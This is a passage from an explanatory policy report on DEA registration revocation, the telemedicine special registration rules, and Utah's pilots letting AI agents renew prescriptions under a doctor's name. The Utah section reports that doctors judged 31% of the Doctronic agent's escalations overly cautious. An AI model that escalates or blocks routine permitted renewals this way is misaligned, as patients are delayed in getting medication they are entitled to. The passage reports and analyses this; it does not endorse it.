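For contested cases, the best compromise is probably to suspend the registration first when the evidence of danger is strong, then hold a hearing within weeks. If the DEA can't provide a hearing in that time, the suspension should lapse. A serious drawback is that a dangerous prescriber would sometimes return to work because the DEA was short of judges, but the rule would also give the DEA a strong reason to have enough of them. Any extension the registrant requests should not count toward the deadline, or a lawyer could end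 the suspension by repeatedly asking for more time.

### How a failed revocation shows itself

Some failures are public because a court rules against the order. Courts blocked Morris & Dickson's suspension within weeks and threw out the order against Neumann's Pharmacy after a year. Other failures appear only when someone compares two registers and finds a doctor with a current DEA registration but no state licence.

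It is harder to tell whether a revocation that looks sound on paper has worked. Suppose the DEA revokes Dr Dietz's registration from 1 March. In April an analyst searches the state's monitoring database for oxycodone dispensed under his registration number since that date and finds six prescriptions. He wrote two of them in February, but the patients didn't collect the tablets until after the revocation. He wrote the other four in March, so either his software still let him sign them or he wrote them on paper, and at least one pharmacy didn't check his registration.

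If the search finds nothing, the analyst should look for Dr Dietz's nine patients. They may have moved to several doctors who are gradually lowering their doses, which would be a good result. They may all be getting the old doses from one doctor at Dr Dietz's address who had never prescribed opioids before. In that case the revocation has probably changed only the name on the prescriptions, much as the barred Michigan podiatrist kept billing Medicare through his partner. If the patients have disappeared from the database, someone should phone them, because people who have taken very large doses for years don't usually stop suddenly.

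## Extending the scheme to telemedicine and its platforms

Dr Lindqvist examined Mr Pruitt's wrist in her clinic before she prescribed oxycodone. If she had met him only on a video call, she would have needed an exception to a federal law that requires an in-person examination. Congress provided for one in 2008, a special registration for telemedicine, but the DEA didn't publish final rules for it until 2 December 2026. By then companies had built large businesses on remote prescribing, and the agency had to decide whether to register them as well as their doctors.

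### One visit in person

Ryan Haight died at 18 of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had bought from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 made it illegal to prescribe a controlled substance over the internet without at least one in-person examination.

DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025) explains that a practitioner who has examined a patient in person once may prescribe him controlled medications remotely indefinitely, even if the visit concerned something else. A doctor who treated a man's sprained ankle in 2015 may therefore prescribe him a sedative by video today if he needs one, while a psychiatrist who has just spent an hour with him on video but never examined him in person may not, unless an exception applies. The requirement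 is crude, but an investigator can check it because a clinic visit leaves an appointment record, a chart and usually a witness.

The Act has seven exceptions. A doctor may prescribe remotely if the patient is in a DEA-registered hospital or clinic, or is in the presence of another registered practitioner. Other exceptions cover the Indian Health Service, declared public health emergencies and certain medical emergencies involving veterans. The DEA and the federal health department can jointly approve further circumstances. The remaining exception is the special registration, which would let a doctor treat patients at home whom she has never met, even when there is no emergency.

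Congress required a doctor seeking a special registration to show a legitimate need for it and to be registered in the state where the patient is. Congress left the details to the DEA, which didn't supply them. In October 2018 Congress passed another law, the SUPPORT Act, which ordered the agency to issue final regulations within a year, but the DEA missed that deadline by seven years.

### A waiver that kept running out

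In March 2020 the DEA used the public health emergency exception to suspend the in-person requirement because of COVID-19. Any registered practitioner could prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V by video and certain addiction medicines by telephone. The waiver didn't require a new registration or any mark on the prescription, so a pharmacist couldn't tell from it whether the practitioner had ever met the patient in person.

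In March 2023, two months before the emergency was due to end, the DEA proposed permanent rules. They would have let doctors start patients on a 30-day supply of many Schedule III to V drugs by video, but the patients would then have needed an in-person visit. Schedule II drugs, including the stimulants that many people take for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), would have required a visit from the start. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency considered a special registration at this point but rejected it as too burdensome for patients and providers.

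The DEA received 38,369 comments in a month. It extended the waiver, held two days of public hearings and extended the waiver again. It then began work on the special registration it had previously rejected. JD Supra's *DEA Announces Three New Telemedicine Rules* reports that a leaked early draft would have kept requiring an in-person visit for Schedule II drugs and limited telemedicine to half of a provider's prescribing.

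The agency extended the waiver four times in all, often at the last moment:

| Action | Announced | Waiver due to end | Days left | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First extension | 10 May 2023 | 11 May 2023 | 1 | 11 November 2023 |
| Second extension | 10 October 2023 | 11 November 2023 | 32 | 31 December 2024 |
| Third extension | 19 November 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 42 | 31 December 2025 |
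| Fourth extension | 30 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 1 | 31 December 2026 |

The first extension also gave existing telemedicine patients an extra year, but the second covered everyone and made that provision unnecessary. An official at the American Telemedicine Association told Healthcare Dive that the fourth extension came at the last minute.

Doctors and patients called the end of the waiver the "telemedicine cliff". Clinics need to know before 30 December whether their January appointments are legal. Fierce Healthcare's *DEA issues 4th extension of telehealth controlled substance flexibilities* quotes a warning that providers book patients at least 30 days ahead, so any delay leads to cancellations and gaps in treatment. Even the two earlier announcements gave only a few days more than 30 days' notice.

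Some of these patients would be in danger if their treatment stopped. Someone who suddenly stops taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, can have seizures. Someone who loses buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, may go back to street drugs. In theory one in-person visit would solve the problem, but it has to be with the prescribing doctor, who may be 500 miles away.

In its fourth extension, the DEA gave two pieces of evidence about how many people might be affected. First, unpublished data showed that 258 health care organisations issued an estimated 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled substances in 2024, of which more than 7 million, about 16%, went to patients who had not first been examined in person. Second, Medicare stopped paying for many telemedicine visits for 41 days in the autumn of 2025, when Congress let its own waiver lapse. In the first 17 days, telemedicine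 visits in traditional Medicare fell by 24%, and by nearly 40% or more in states including Florida and New York.

The Medicare figures show how fast a lapse takes effect, but not how many people went without care, because some patients probably saw a doctor in person instead. A lapse in the DEA's waiver might well have been worse. Some doctors kept seeing Medicare patients in the hope that Congress would pay them later, but a doctor can't write an illegal prescription in the hope that it will be made legal later.

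Each extension prevented that harm but left the weak controls of March 2020 in place for about another year. Two narrower rules took effect at the end of 2025. One lets doctors prescribe buprenorphine for up to six months after a remote consultation, and the other covers practitioners at the Veterans Health Administration.

### What the DEA proposed in January 2025

The DEA proposed three special registrations on 17 January 2025, three days before a change of president. One would cover controlled substances in Schedules III to V, and a more advanced one would add Schedule II for certain specialists. The third would be for telemedicine companies, which the proposal called platforms.

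After a three-year delay, the proposal would also have required prescribers to search the monitoring programmes of all fifty states before each prescription. For Schedule II drugs, it would have required the prescriber and patient to be in the same state and limited telemedicine to less than half of the prescriber's Schedule II prescriptions.

Doctors' groups particularly disliked the 50% cap. Suppose a psychiatrist writes 60 Schedule II prescriptions a month by video and 40 in person. To comply, she would have to cut 21 of the video prescriptions, leaving 39 out of a total of 79. The 21 patients affected would be no worse candidates for treatment than the others. A careless colleague could meet the cap by prescribing more in person. The American Psychiatric Association warned that the cap "could lead to significant disruptions in patient care" (Psychiatric News, *New Rule Allows Controlled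 Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth*, 2026).

The DEA received 6,475 comments, about a sixth as many as in 2023. The final rule is a good deal looser than the proposal:

| | Proposal, January 2025 | Final rule, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine platforms | Must register | No registration |
| Monitoring databases to check | All states, after three years | The patient's state, the prescriber's, and some others |
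| Share of Schedule II prescriptions by telemedicine | Less than 50% | No limit |
| Location for Schedule II | Prescriber and patient in the same state | No such requirement |
| Registration numbers on a prescription | Up to four | One, with a suffix for the state |

### How the final rule works

The final rule keeps two of the three registrations. The Telemedicine Prescribing Registration covers Schedules III to V, and the Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration adds Schedule II. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists the seven specialties that qualify for the advanced registration: psychiatry, hospice, palliative care, long-term care, pediatrics, neurology and oncology. Psychiatric nurse practitioners and physician assistants can qualify if certified in the specialty. Those without certification need a formal agreement with a registered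 doctor.

None of this affects Dr Lindqvist's treatment of Mr Pruitt, because she has examined him. If a patient she hasn't examined asks her by video for a sleeping pill, she will need the basic special registration to prescribe it. If that patient asks for oxycodone, she will have to see them in person or use another exception, because family medicine isn't on the list.

A special registrant also needs a State Telemedicine Registration for each state where she has patients but no ordinary DEA registration. Despite the name, it is issued by the DEA. It meets the Ryan Haight Act's condition that the doctor be registered where the patient is. A psychiatrist with an ordinary registration at home and patients in nine other states will pay $55 for each of the nine, or $495 every three years. Nine ordinary registrations would cost $7,992. She still has to obey the law in her own state and in the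 patient's, so a state can refuse to let her practise there.

Before prescribing, she has to check state monitoring databases. The DEA dropped the nationwide check because the comments and its own review of state law persuaded it that the check would be impracticable. The final rule instead requires her to search the databases of:

- the state where the patient is
- the state where she is
- every state that has a data-sharing agreement with either of them
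- any other state where she has reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription.

The first three items are almost the same as the check the DEA had proposed for the three-year interim, so the agency has made the interim version permanent and added to it. Suppose a psychiatrist in Massachusetts treats a patient in Vermont who spends her winters in Florida. The psychiatrist has to search the databases of Massachusetts, Vermont, their data-sharing partners and Florida. If Massachusetts and Vermont share data with most of the country, her search is close to the nationwide check. Software can send a search to many states at once, so this may take her little time, but only if her state's database and her software are set up for it.

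The last item is harder to judge. Looking in Florida makes sense if the patient winters there, but an investigator will decide years later whether the doctor had reason to know this. A doctor who asks her patients few questions will seldom have such a reason. A better rule would require her to ask where the patient has filled prescriptions in the past year and to record the answer.

From January 2028, a prescription under a special registration must carry the doctor's telemedicine number and a suffix for the patient's state. Pharmacists and investigators will then be able to tell that the doctor prescribed remotely to someone she hadn't examined, which they couldn't do under the 2020 waiver. Pharmacies will start reporting these prescriptions to the DEA on the same date, and prescribers will have to keep a record of each patient's identification in the chart. Prescribers' annual reports don't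 begin until 2032.

The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the old waiver continues until the end of 15 August. The DEA expects to open applications around 15 June, which gives prescribers about two months to apply. Those who apply by 15 August can keep prescribing by video until the DEA decides, but those who apply later have to wait for its decision.

This is a good way to keep patients from losing treatment if the DEA is slow. But it also lets an unsuitable applicant carry on until the DEA decides. That wait could be long, because the DEA's registration specialists were already stretched and will now have to judge whether each applicant has a legitimate need.

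### What each side wanted

The DEA's best argument for extra controls is that doctors themselves doubt how well they can assess patients on a screen. In a 2021 survey, 67% of physicians worried that they had missed signs of drug misuse during the pandemic, and 75% thought telemedicine limited their ability to judge a patient's risk. The DEA admits that the survey's sponsor, Quest Diagnostics, might have an interest in the results because it sells laboratory tests. The agency therefore added federal figures in which only about 4% to 6% of physicians, depending on specialty, felt that telemedicine fully provided the same care as a visit. However, that is a demanding standard, since a doctor could think telemedicine slightly worse than a visit but far better than no care.

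The DEA (2026) said when it announced the final rule that the rule balances access to care with preventing diversion to the illegal market. Its officials also stressed that patients would no longer depend on repeated extensions.

The telehealth industry got most of what it asked for. *ATA ACTION APPLAUDS LANDMARK DEA FINAL RULE ESTABLISHING PERMANENT SPECIAL REGISTRATION (Cardillo, 2026)*, a statement from the American Telemedicine Association's lobbying arm, welcomes a framework that lets a practice be national and entirely online. The industry's best argument is that specialists are concentrated in some places while patients live everywhere. A same-state rule would have done nothing for a patient whose state has too few psychiatrists.

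The group still objects to the exclusion of primary care from Schedule II prescribing and to the open-ended database check. It also wanted the DEA to tell pharmacists which features of a telemedicine prescription should count as warning signs, but the agency declined. This complaint is fair, because pharmacists have traditionally been suspicious of out-of-state prescribers, who will often be normal under the new rule. A cautious pharmacist may refuse legitimate prescriptions and leave patients without their medication.

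Physicians' groups wanted doctors to decide for themselves which patients they could treat remotely. The American Medical Association's *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances* credits the DEA with following the association's advice on the 50% cap, the nationwide check and the addition of oncologists. The association also persuaded the agency to accept photographic identification that a government didn't issue. The groups' best argument is that limits on numbers and places don't show whether a particular prescription is right. This argument is weaker for identification, because a looser standard makes it easier for one person to enrol as several patients.

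Patients have an interest in both easy access to drugs and careful screening. The Alliance for Connected Care, a group that campaigns for telehealth, warned during 2026 that patients would lose important medicines if the DEA neither issued a rule nor granted another extension by the end of the year. For a patient with no car and no psychiatrist nearby, an in-person requirement can amount to a refusal. But the death of Ryan Haight, who was also a patient, is the best argument for requiring somebody to look closely at the person asking for the drug.

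### When a company sets the pace

The most important provision the DEA dropped was platform registration. In the final rule, the DEA says it is no longer pursuing this "at this time", which leaves it free to try again.

The agency had made a serious case for it. By its account, many platforms advertise for patients, match them with clinicians who work for the company, and charge a monthly subscription. Some gave clinicians incentives to prescribe controlled drugs or controlled what they prescribed. The proposal would have covered any platform that met one of four tests:

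- It advertised controlled substances.
- It had a financial interest in how many the clinicians prescribed.
- It influenced their clinical decisions.
- It held the prescriptions or medical records.

Hospitals, clinics, insurers and mainly in-person local practices would have been exempt.

The legal basis was less secure. Federal law requires "practitioners" who dispense controlled drugs to register, and the DEA argued that a platform counts as one because the definition includes hospitals and other permitted entities as well as individuals. It also pointed out that Congress already requires some intermediaries to register, such as a clinic where a patient takes a video call. But the definition refers to people and organisations that the law permits to dispense, and a company that runs a website and a payroll may have no such permission. The proposal would also have required a platform to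 hold an ordinary DEA registration first, which some might have been unable to get.

The case of Done Global, a California company that treated ADHD online, shows why the DEA wanted its rules to cover platforms. In June 2024 federal agents arrested its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody. The DEA's proposal summarises the accusations without naming the company. Done allegedly gave patients easy access to Adderall and other stimulants for a monthly fee, and the two executives allegedly arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills, often with no legitimate medical purpose. Prosecutors described it as a $100 million scheme.

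Prosecutors said the company paid prescribers based on the number of patients who received prescriptions, and nothing for follow-up visits. Its software could generate a refill request every month. In November 2025 a jury in San Francisco convicted He and Brody of conspiring to distribute controlled substances and to commit health care fraud. The drug charges carry up to 20 years in prison.

At sixty pills a month, 40 million pills is about 670,000 one-month prescriptions. Licensed people had to sign them, and each could be traced and could lose a registration. So most of the conditions for holding a prescriber accountable were met, yet the company kept operating.

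Nobody adds up prescriptions by company. Suppose a platform has 200 nurse practitioners who each write 100 stimulant prescriptions a month. An analyst who ranks prescribers may see nothing odd about any of them, although the company is responsible for 20,000 prescriptions a month. The proposal would have put the platform's number on each prescription, so an analyst could find the total in minutes. The final rule's telemedicine number identifies the prescriber and the patient's state, but not the company.

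Another reason is that the company can replace the prescriber. If a nurse practitioner insists on follow-up visits, she earns less, and a colleague can take her patients. If the DEA revokes her registration, the company can reassign her patients that afternoon and keep the same pay scheme. Revoking enough registrations might eventually deter recruits, but even the uncontested cases described earlier took eight months or more.

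The company may also hold the evidence a clinician needs to justify her prescriptions. Some clinicians told the DEA that they lost access to their own patients' records when they left a platform. Dr Lindqvist satisfied an investigator by producing a chart that included an X-ray, but a former platform prescriber might be asked about thirty prescriptions and have no charts to show, even if she had examined every patient carefully.

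Prosecutors convicted Done's executives without any platform registration, and the threat of prison is worse than the loss of a licence. But prosecutors have to prove a crime, and by then much of the harm has happened. In May 2022, two years before the arrests, the big pharmacy chains CVS and Walmart stopped filling controlled-substance prescriptions from Done and from Cerebral, another online mental health company. The chains had to work out for themselves which prescribers belonged to which company.

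In November 2024, Cerebral agreed to pay more than $3.6 million under a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back charges if a company keeps certain terms. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn had investigated business practices that they said encouraged the unauthorised distribution of controlled substances. Cerebral had stopped prescribing most controlled drugs in 2022, after the practices became public. The payment was less than a tenth of one percent of the $4.8 billion at which investors had valued the company in late 2021. Cerebral was worth far less by 2024, and a larger penalty might have closed it, but the amount would hardly deter a company considering the same business model today.

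Individual sanctions are therefore necessary but not enough when a company controls the pay, the pace of work and the records. A prescriber who can lose her registration has a reason to refuse a bad instruction, but someone must also be able to act against the company that gives it.

Registration wouldn't guarantee quick action. Morris & Dickson, the drug distributor, was registered, and the DEA still took five years to reach a decision against it. A platform could also register through a shell company. To be useful, a platform registration would have to cover the owners and require the company to disclose how it pays prescribers.

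Acting against a platform can also abruptly cut off its patients' treatment. On the day of the Done arrests, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that 30,000 to 50,000 adults might lose access to their stimulants. Many of them presumably had ADHD and had done nothing wrong. Some might turn to pills sold online or on the street, which can contain fentanyl. A regulator who knows that stopping a company will leave this many patients without treatment has a reason to hesitate, and the reason gets stronger as the company grows.

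A platform should have to plan for its closure before it opens. Under the plan, prescribers would get copies of their patients' records, and patients would get the names of other practices that had agreed to take them and a short supply of medication while they changed practices. The DEA could also require a company code on each telemedicine prescription without first settling whether a platform is a "practitioner". Prescribing software will have to change for the new number by January 2028 anyway, so adding the code at the same time would cost little.

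## Deciding whose name goes on a prescription chosen by AI

At Done Global, the online ADHD company, a licensed person still signed every prescription. Doctronic has built an AI agent that can decide for itself whether to renew a patient's prescription. The agent has been in a pilot in Utah since January 2026, for common drugs such as blood-pressure tablets. It has no licence, so a doctor's name goes on the prescription. In the first phase a doctor also approves each renewal. In later phases the doctor may provide only the name, and the state has agreed not to discipline doctors for that.

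### Why software can't hold the credentials

The Controlled Substances Act defines a practitioner as a doctor, dentist, hospital or other "person" whom federal or state law permits to dispense controlled drugs. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't issue a prescription for these drugs. A company that owns the software is a legal person, but it can't issue one either, because the DEA's rules let only an individual practitioner do so.

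For other drugs, the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to administer the drug. States do the licensing, and their medical boards license people, not software. An AI system can't get its own NPI either, because CMS issues those to people and organisations that provide health care.

Few state laws mention AI prescribing. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks whether existing definitions of "prescriber" exclude AI unless a legislature expressly includes it, and whether a renewal that is valid in Utah is valid at a pharmacy in another state. Some states have restricted the credentials AI can claim. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title, and California has barred AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence.

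H.R. 238, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved, cleared or authorised the system itself. The bill wouldn't amend the Controlled Substances Act, so the system still couldn't prescribe oxycodone. It is still pending and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

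Utah's pilots probably wouldn't meet the first condition, because the state legislature has let officials suspend enforcement of rules but hasn't authorised any AI system to prescribe. The bill also has no provision for identifying individual AI systems or for disciplining them. A state that wanted either provision would have to add it to its own statute.

### A renewal in Utah, step by step

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can negotiate a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which the state agrees not to enforce specified rules against an AI pilot as long as the pilot follows the contract's terms. Doctronic signed one in October 2025 with the office and the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office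 of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) is the signed contract, despite its title.

Suppose Carol Jessup, an invented patient in Moab, has taken lisinopril for her blood pressure for six years and has three tablets left. A renewal goes like this:

1. She opens a free account. Doctronic has to tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state.
2. An outside company checks her identity to a federal standard, Identity Assurance Level 2. This comes from the scale with which NIST replaced the one that the DEA still uses for doctors.
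3. She photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software matches her name and reads the drug and the dose.
4. The software searches Surescripts, the network that carries most electronic prescriptions in the country, for anything more recent. If another doctor has changed her dose, a human doctor takes over.
5. The software asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
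6. It either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor.
7. The prescription goes to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it back to a Doctronic doctor.

Jessup pays $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account of the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore. The agent may renew only drugs on an agreed list, and it may not start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, Jessup has to see a clinician. The list originally had 192 entries and excluded controlled substances. The state has since removed one entry, a headache remedy containing butalbital, a sedative that federal law controls on its own but exempts in some mixtures.

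The agreement includes an identity check on the patient, because one person with several accounts could collect several supplies of a drug. It has no matching check on the doctor whose name goes on the prescription. The DEA's identity checks on doctors apply only to prescriptions for controlled substances.

The agreement reduces the amount of human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
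|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy gets it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can advance. This is an improvement because, under the original terms, 250 patients renewing cholesterol tablets could have led to unsupervised renewals of blood thinners.

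What happens in phase two is less clear. Dinsmore describes a random sample of about 10% after the first phase, which would skip the full review of the next 1,000 patients.

Every month Doctronic must report how many requests the agent approved and denied, how often doctors agreed, and a random selection of cases. It must also report complaints and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but it has no duty to look for harm. If a bad renewal put Jessup in hospital, Doctronic might never hear about it, and the harm would be missing from the report.

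Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and the legal protection stops when the notice arrives. Unlike a doctor whose registration the DEA wants to revoke, Doctronic has no right to a hearing first, because the state never gave it a licence, only a promise not to enforce certain rules. The notice doesn't shut down the software, so if Doctronic kept operating, the Division would have to bring an ordinary case for unlicensed practice.

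### The doctor who is only a name

The most unusual clause is section 15(D) of Schedule A. The Division agrees not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider, employed or contracted by Doctronic, for acting as the named prescriber on a renewal. The named prescriber is the licensed person whose name appears on a prescription, whether or not that person made the decision. The clause applies only if the provider has no other part in the renewal and does not interact directly with a patient or another health care provider.

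Under section 15(D), an AI agent decides what to prescribe and the doctor's name is added afterwards. Dr Lindqvist's receptionist, by contrast, may only write up what the doctor has already decided. Without section 15(D), a doctor who let prescriptions go out under her name without reading them would risk her licence.

Suppose a fictional Dr Neil Harker is the named prescriber on Jessup's renewal. In phase one he reads her answers and approves the renewal, so the clause may well not cover him, because he has done more than supply his name. In phase three the agent can approve the same renewal while he is asleep, and the clause protects him. The Division could therefore discipline him for a careless review in phase one, but not for leaving the file unread in phase three.

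The second condition makes this worse. If a pharmacist rings to ask about Jessup's dose and Dr Harker takes the call, he has interacted with another provider and may lose his protection for that renewal. The condition has some logic, because a doctor who discusses a patient is practising medicine in the ordinary way and should meet the ordinary standards. But it also gives him a reason to leave such calls to somebody else. Utah could have protected doctors who follow an agreed review procedure that includes answering pharmacists' questions.

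The state's description is hard to reconcile with the clause. In its FAQ, the state tells patients that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals "are untouched". At best, the standards still exist but the Division has agreed not to apply them to some doctors. The FAQ also says that a doctor signs and approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". In the second case, the doctor has approved a set of rules but has never seen the prescription. The DEA wouldn't accept that for a controlled substance, because the prescriber has to sign each of those prescriptions individually.

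Some protection for named doctors may have been unavoidable, because few would put their names to thousands of renewals they had no time to read if they could lose their licence over any one of them. Under the clause, a doctor named on a phase-three renewal no longer risks losing a Utah licence over it.

### Which liabilities remain

The agreement binds only the Division. An injured patient can still sue, and federal law and most state law still apply.

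| Who might act | Against the named doctor | Against Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| An injured patient | Can sue for malpractice | Can sue, but courts haven't settled what the company owes |
| Division of Professional Licensing | Won't act if the doctor was only the named prescriber | Won't act over unlicensed renewals while Doctronic keeps the terms |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Has no power over the licence | Can end the agreement at any time |
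| DEA | Has no part in these renewals | Has no part in these renewals |

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any harm it causes. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said it isn't clear whether the company behind the AI will have the same responsibility. Courts haven't decided, she said, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI and describes the policy as the first of its kind.

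Doctronic's terms of service, however, included a claim that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", to which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) objected in a memorandum of 6 May. The same section limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who had paid $4 could therefore recover at most $200, even if a wrongly renewed blood thinner had caused a stroke. The office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the limit lifted for renewals in the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

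According to the state's current FAQ, participants may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. These requirements help patients more than section 15(D) hurts them, because a patient with a damaged kidney needs compensation more than she needs a doctor to lose his licence. But insurance spreads the cost of mistakes, and an insured company with a popular product could afford quite a few. Doctronic must also cover the office and the Division for any claims arising from its work in the pilot.

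### What the first five months showed

In May the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. In the remaining cases, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

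For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, the second backed the AI | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor backed it | 2 |
| AI escalated and the doctor agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

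These are encouraging numbers for a new system, but Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and they judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked Jessup about the dizziness that started last month, the reviewing doctor wouldn't know about it and might well agree with the renewal. The percentages also don't measure what happened to patients afterwards. Fierce Healthcare adds that the sample was small.

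The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but never lower it. If a second doctor had reviewed every renewal, and had also questioned 9% of those the first accepted, both doctors would have agreed with the AI in only about 83% of cases. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The published percentages can't establish that, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals the first accepted.

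The company and the state also drew different lessons from the 31%. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it. At $4 a renewal, Doctronic can't afford many minutes of a doctor's time, so it has a reason to want fewer escalations. The state says in its FAQ that companies gain nothing under its agreements by escalating less, but the Doctronic agreement contains no payment or penalty that would remove this incentive.

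According to an earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about three months. Doctronic's own analysis rated the cases in which its agent and its doctors disagreed as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly reduced the chance of harm to typical users. The office has since begun an independent evaluation, which should be more reliable than the company's figures.

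### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued on medical grounds that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reassesses the dose, looks for side effects and interactions, and checks that the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without these checks can spend years on a treatment that no longer suits her.

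The two state agencies refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), they pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the usual standard of care. Medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the board's role was advisory. The agencies also complained that the 11 of 14 board members who signed should have acted in a public meeting. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Axios that the company was "participating in the process as designed" (*Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026).

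The agencies' main defence was sound in April but applies only to phase one. The later phases allow an agent to renew prescriptions alone, which is what worried the board. A state that expects to rely on doctors' names should probably also have consulted its advisers on licensing doctors before it signed.

Neither side had much evidence about the alternative to the agent. In its May memorandum, the office noted that ordinary clinics often process renewals in a queue, where a covering doctor may barely look at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or whatever quantity they last dispensed, without asking a doctor. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so some patients would probably go without medication if the agent weren't available. But the office conceded that missing records do the most harm in long-term conditions, which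 are the ones the pilot treats.

The objection changed the pilot. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and it has since come off the list. The memorandum also proposed extra questions and regular doctor's visits for patients on blood thinners. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full history or accept a free video visit, but did not require the company to obtain that history. The medical board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

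### Psychiatric drugs and acne creams

In spring 2026, Utah signed a second agreement for AI prescription renewals, this time with Legion Health. It also lasts 12 months and uses phased review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it covers only maintenance drugs for mental health that aren't controlled substances, such as common antidepressants. The list is narrower than Doctronic's but not necessarily safer, because a patient whose depression is getting worse may not tell a chatbot.

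In October, Utah added three more pilots and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's pilot is the biggest step because its AI is allowed to diagnose acne and issue a patient's first prescription for it (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

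Nolla may prescribe only creams and other skin treatments. It must turn away minors, pregnant or breastfeeding patients and people with severe acne, or escalate their cases. Its first phase is stricter than Doctronic's because two independent Utah doctors must approve each prescription before it goes out. To reach the second phase, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between doctors and the AI over hundreds of cases, without missing any condition that should have stopped it. It must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to a doctor for approval.

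The definition of agreement can determine whether a system passes Nolla's test. In Doctronic's early results, first reviewers agreed in 91% of cases, which would fail the test, but at least one reviewer agreed in 97%, which would pass. If Nolla may count a case as agreement when only one of its two doctors approves, the threshold is much easier to meet than it looks.

Prescriptions in all of these pilots carry a licensed doctor's name and NPI. The office has about 40 more proposals to assess. The state's slides for the medical board also describe a longer-term idea of treating AI more like a doctor. The FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the Division would discipline it afterwards. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for a licensing framework for AI, according to TechTarget.

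### Whether the Doctronic pilot was extended

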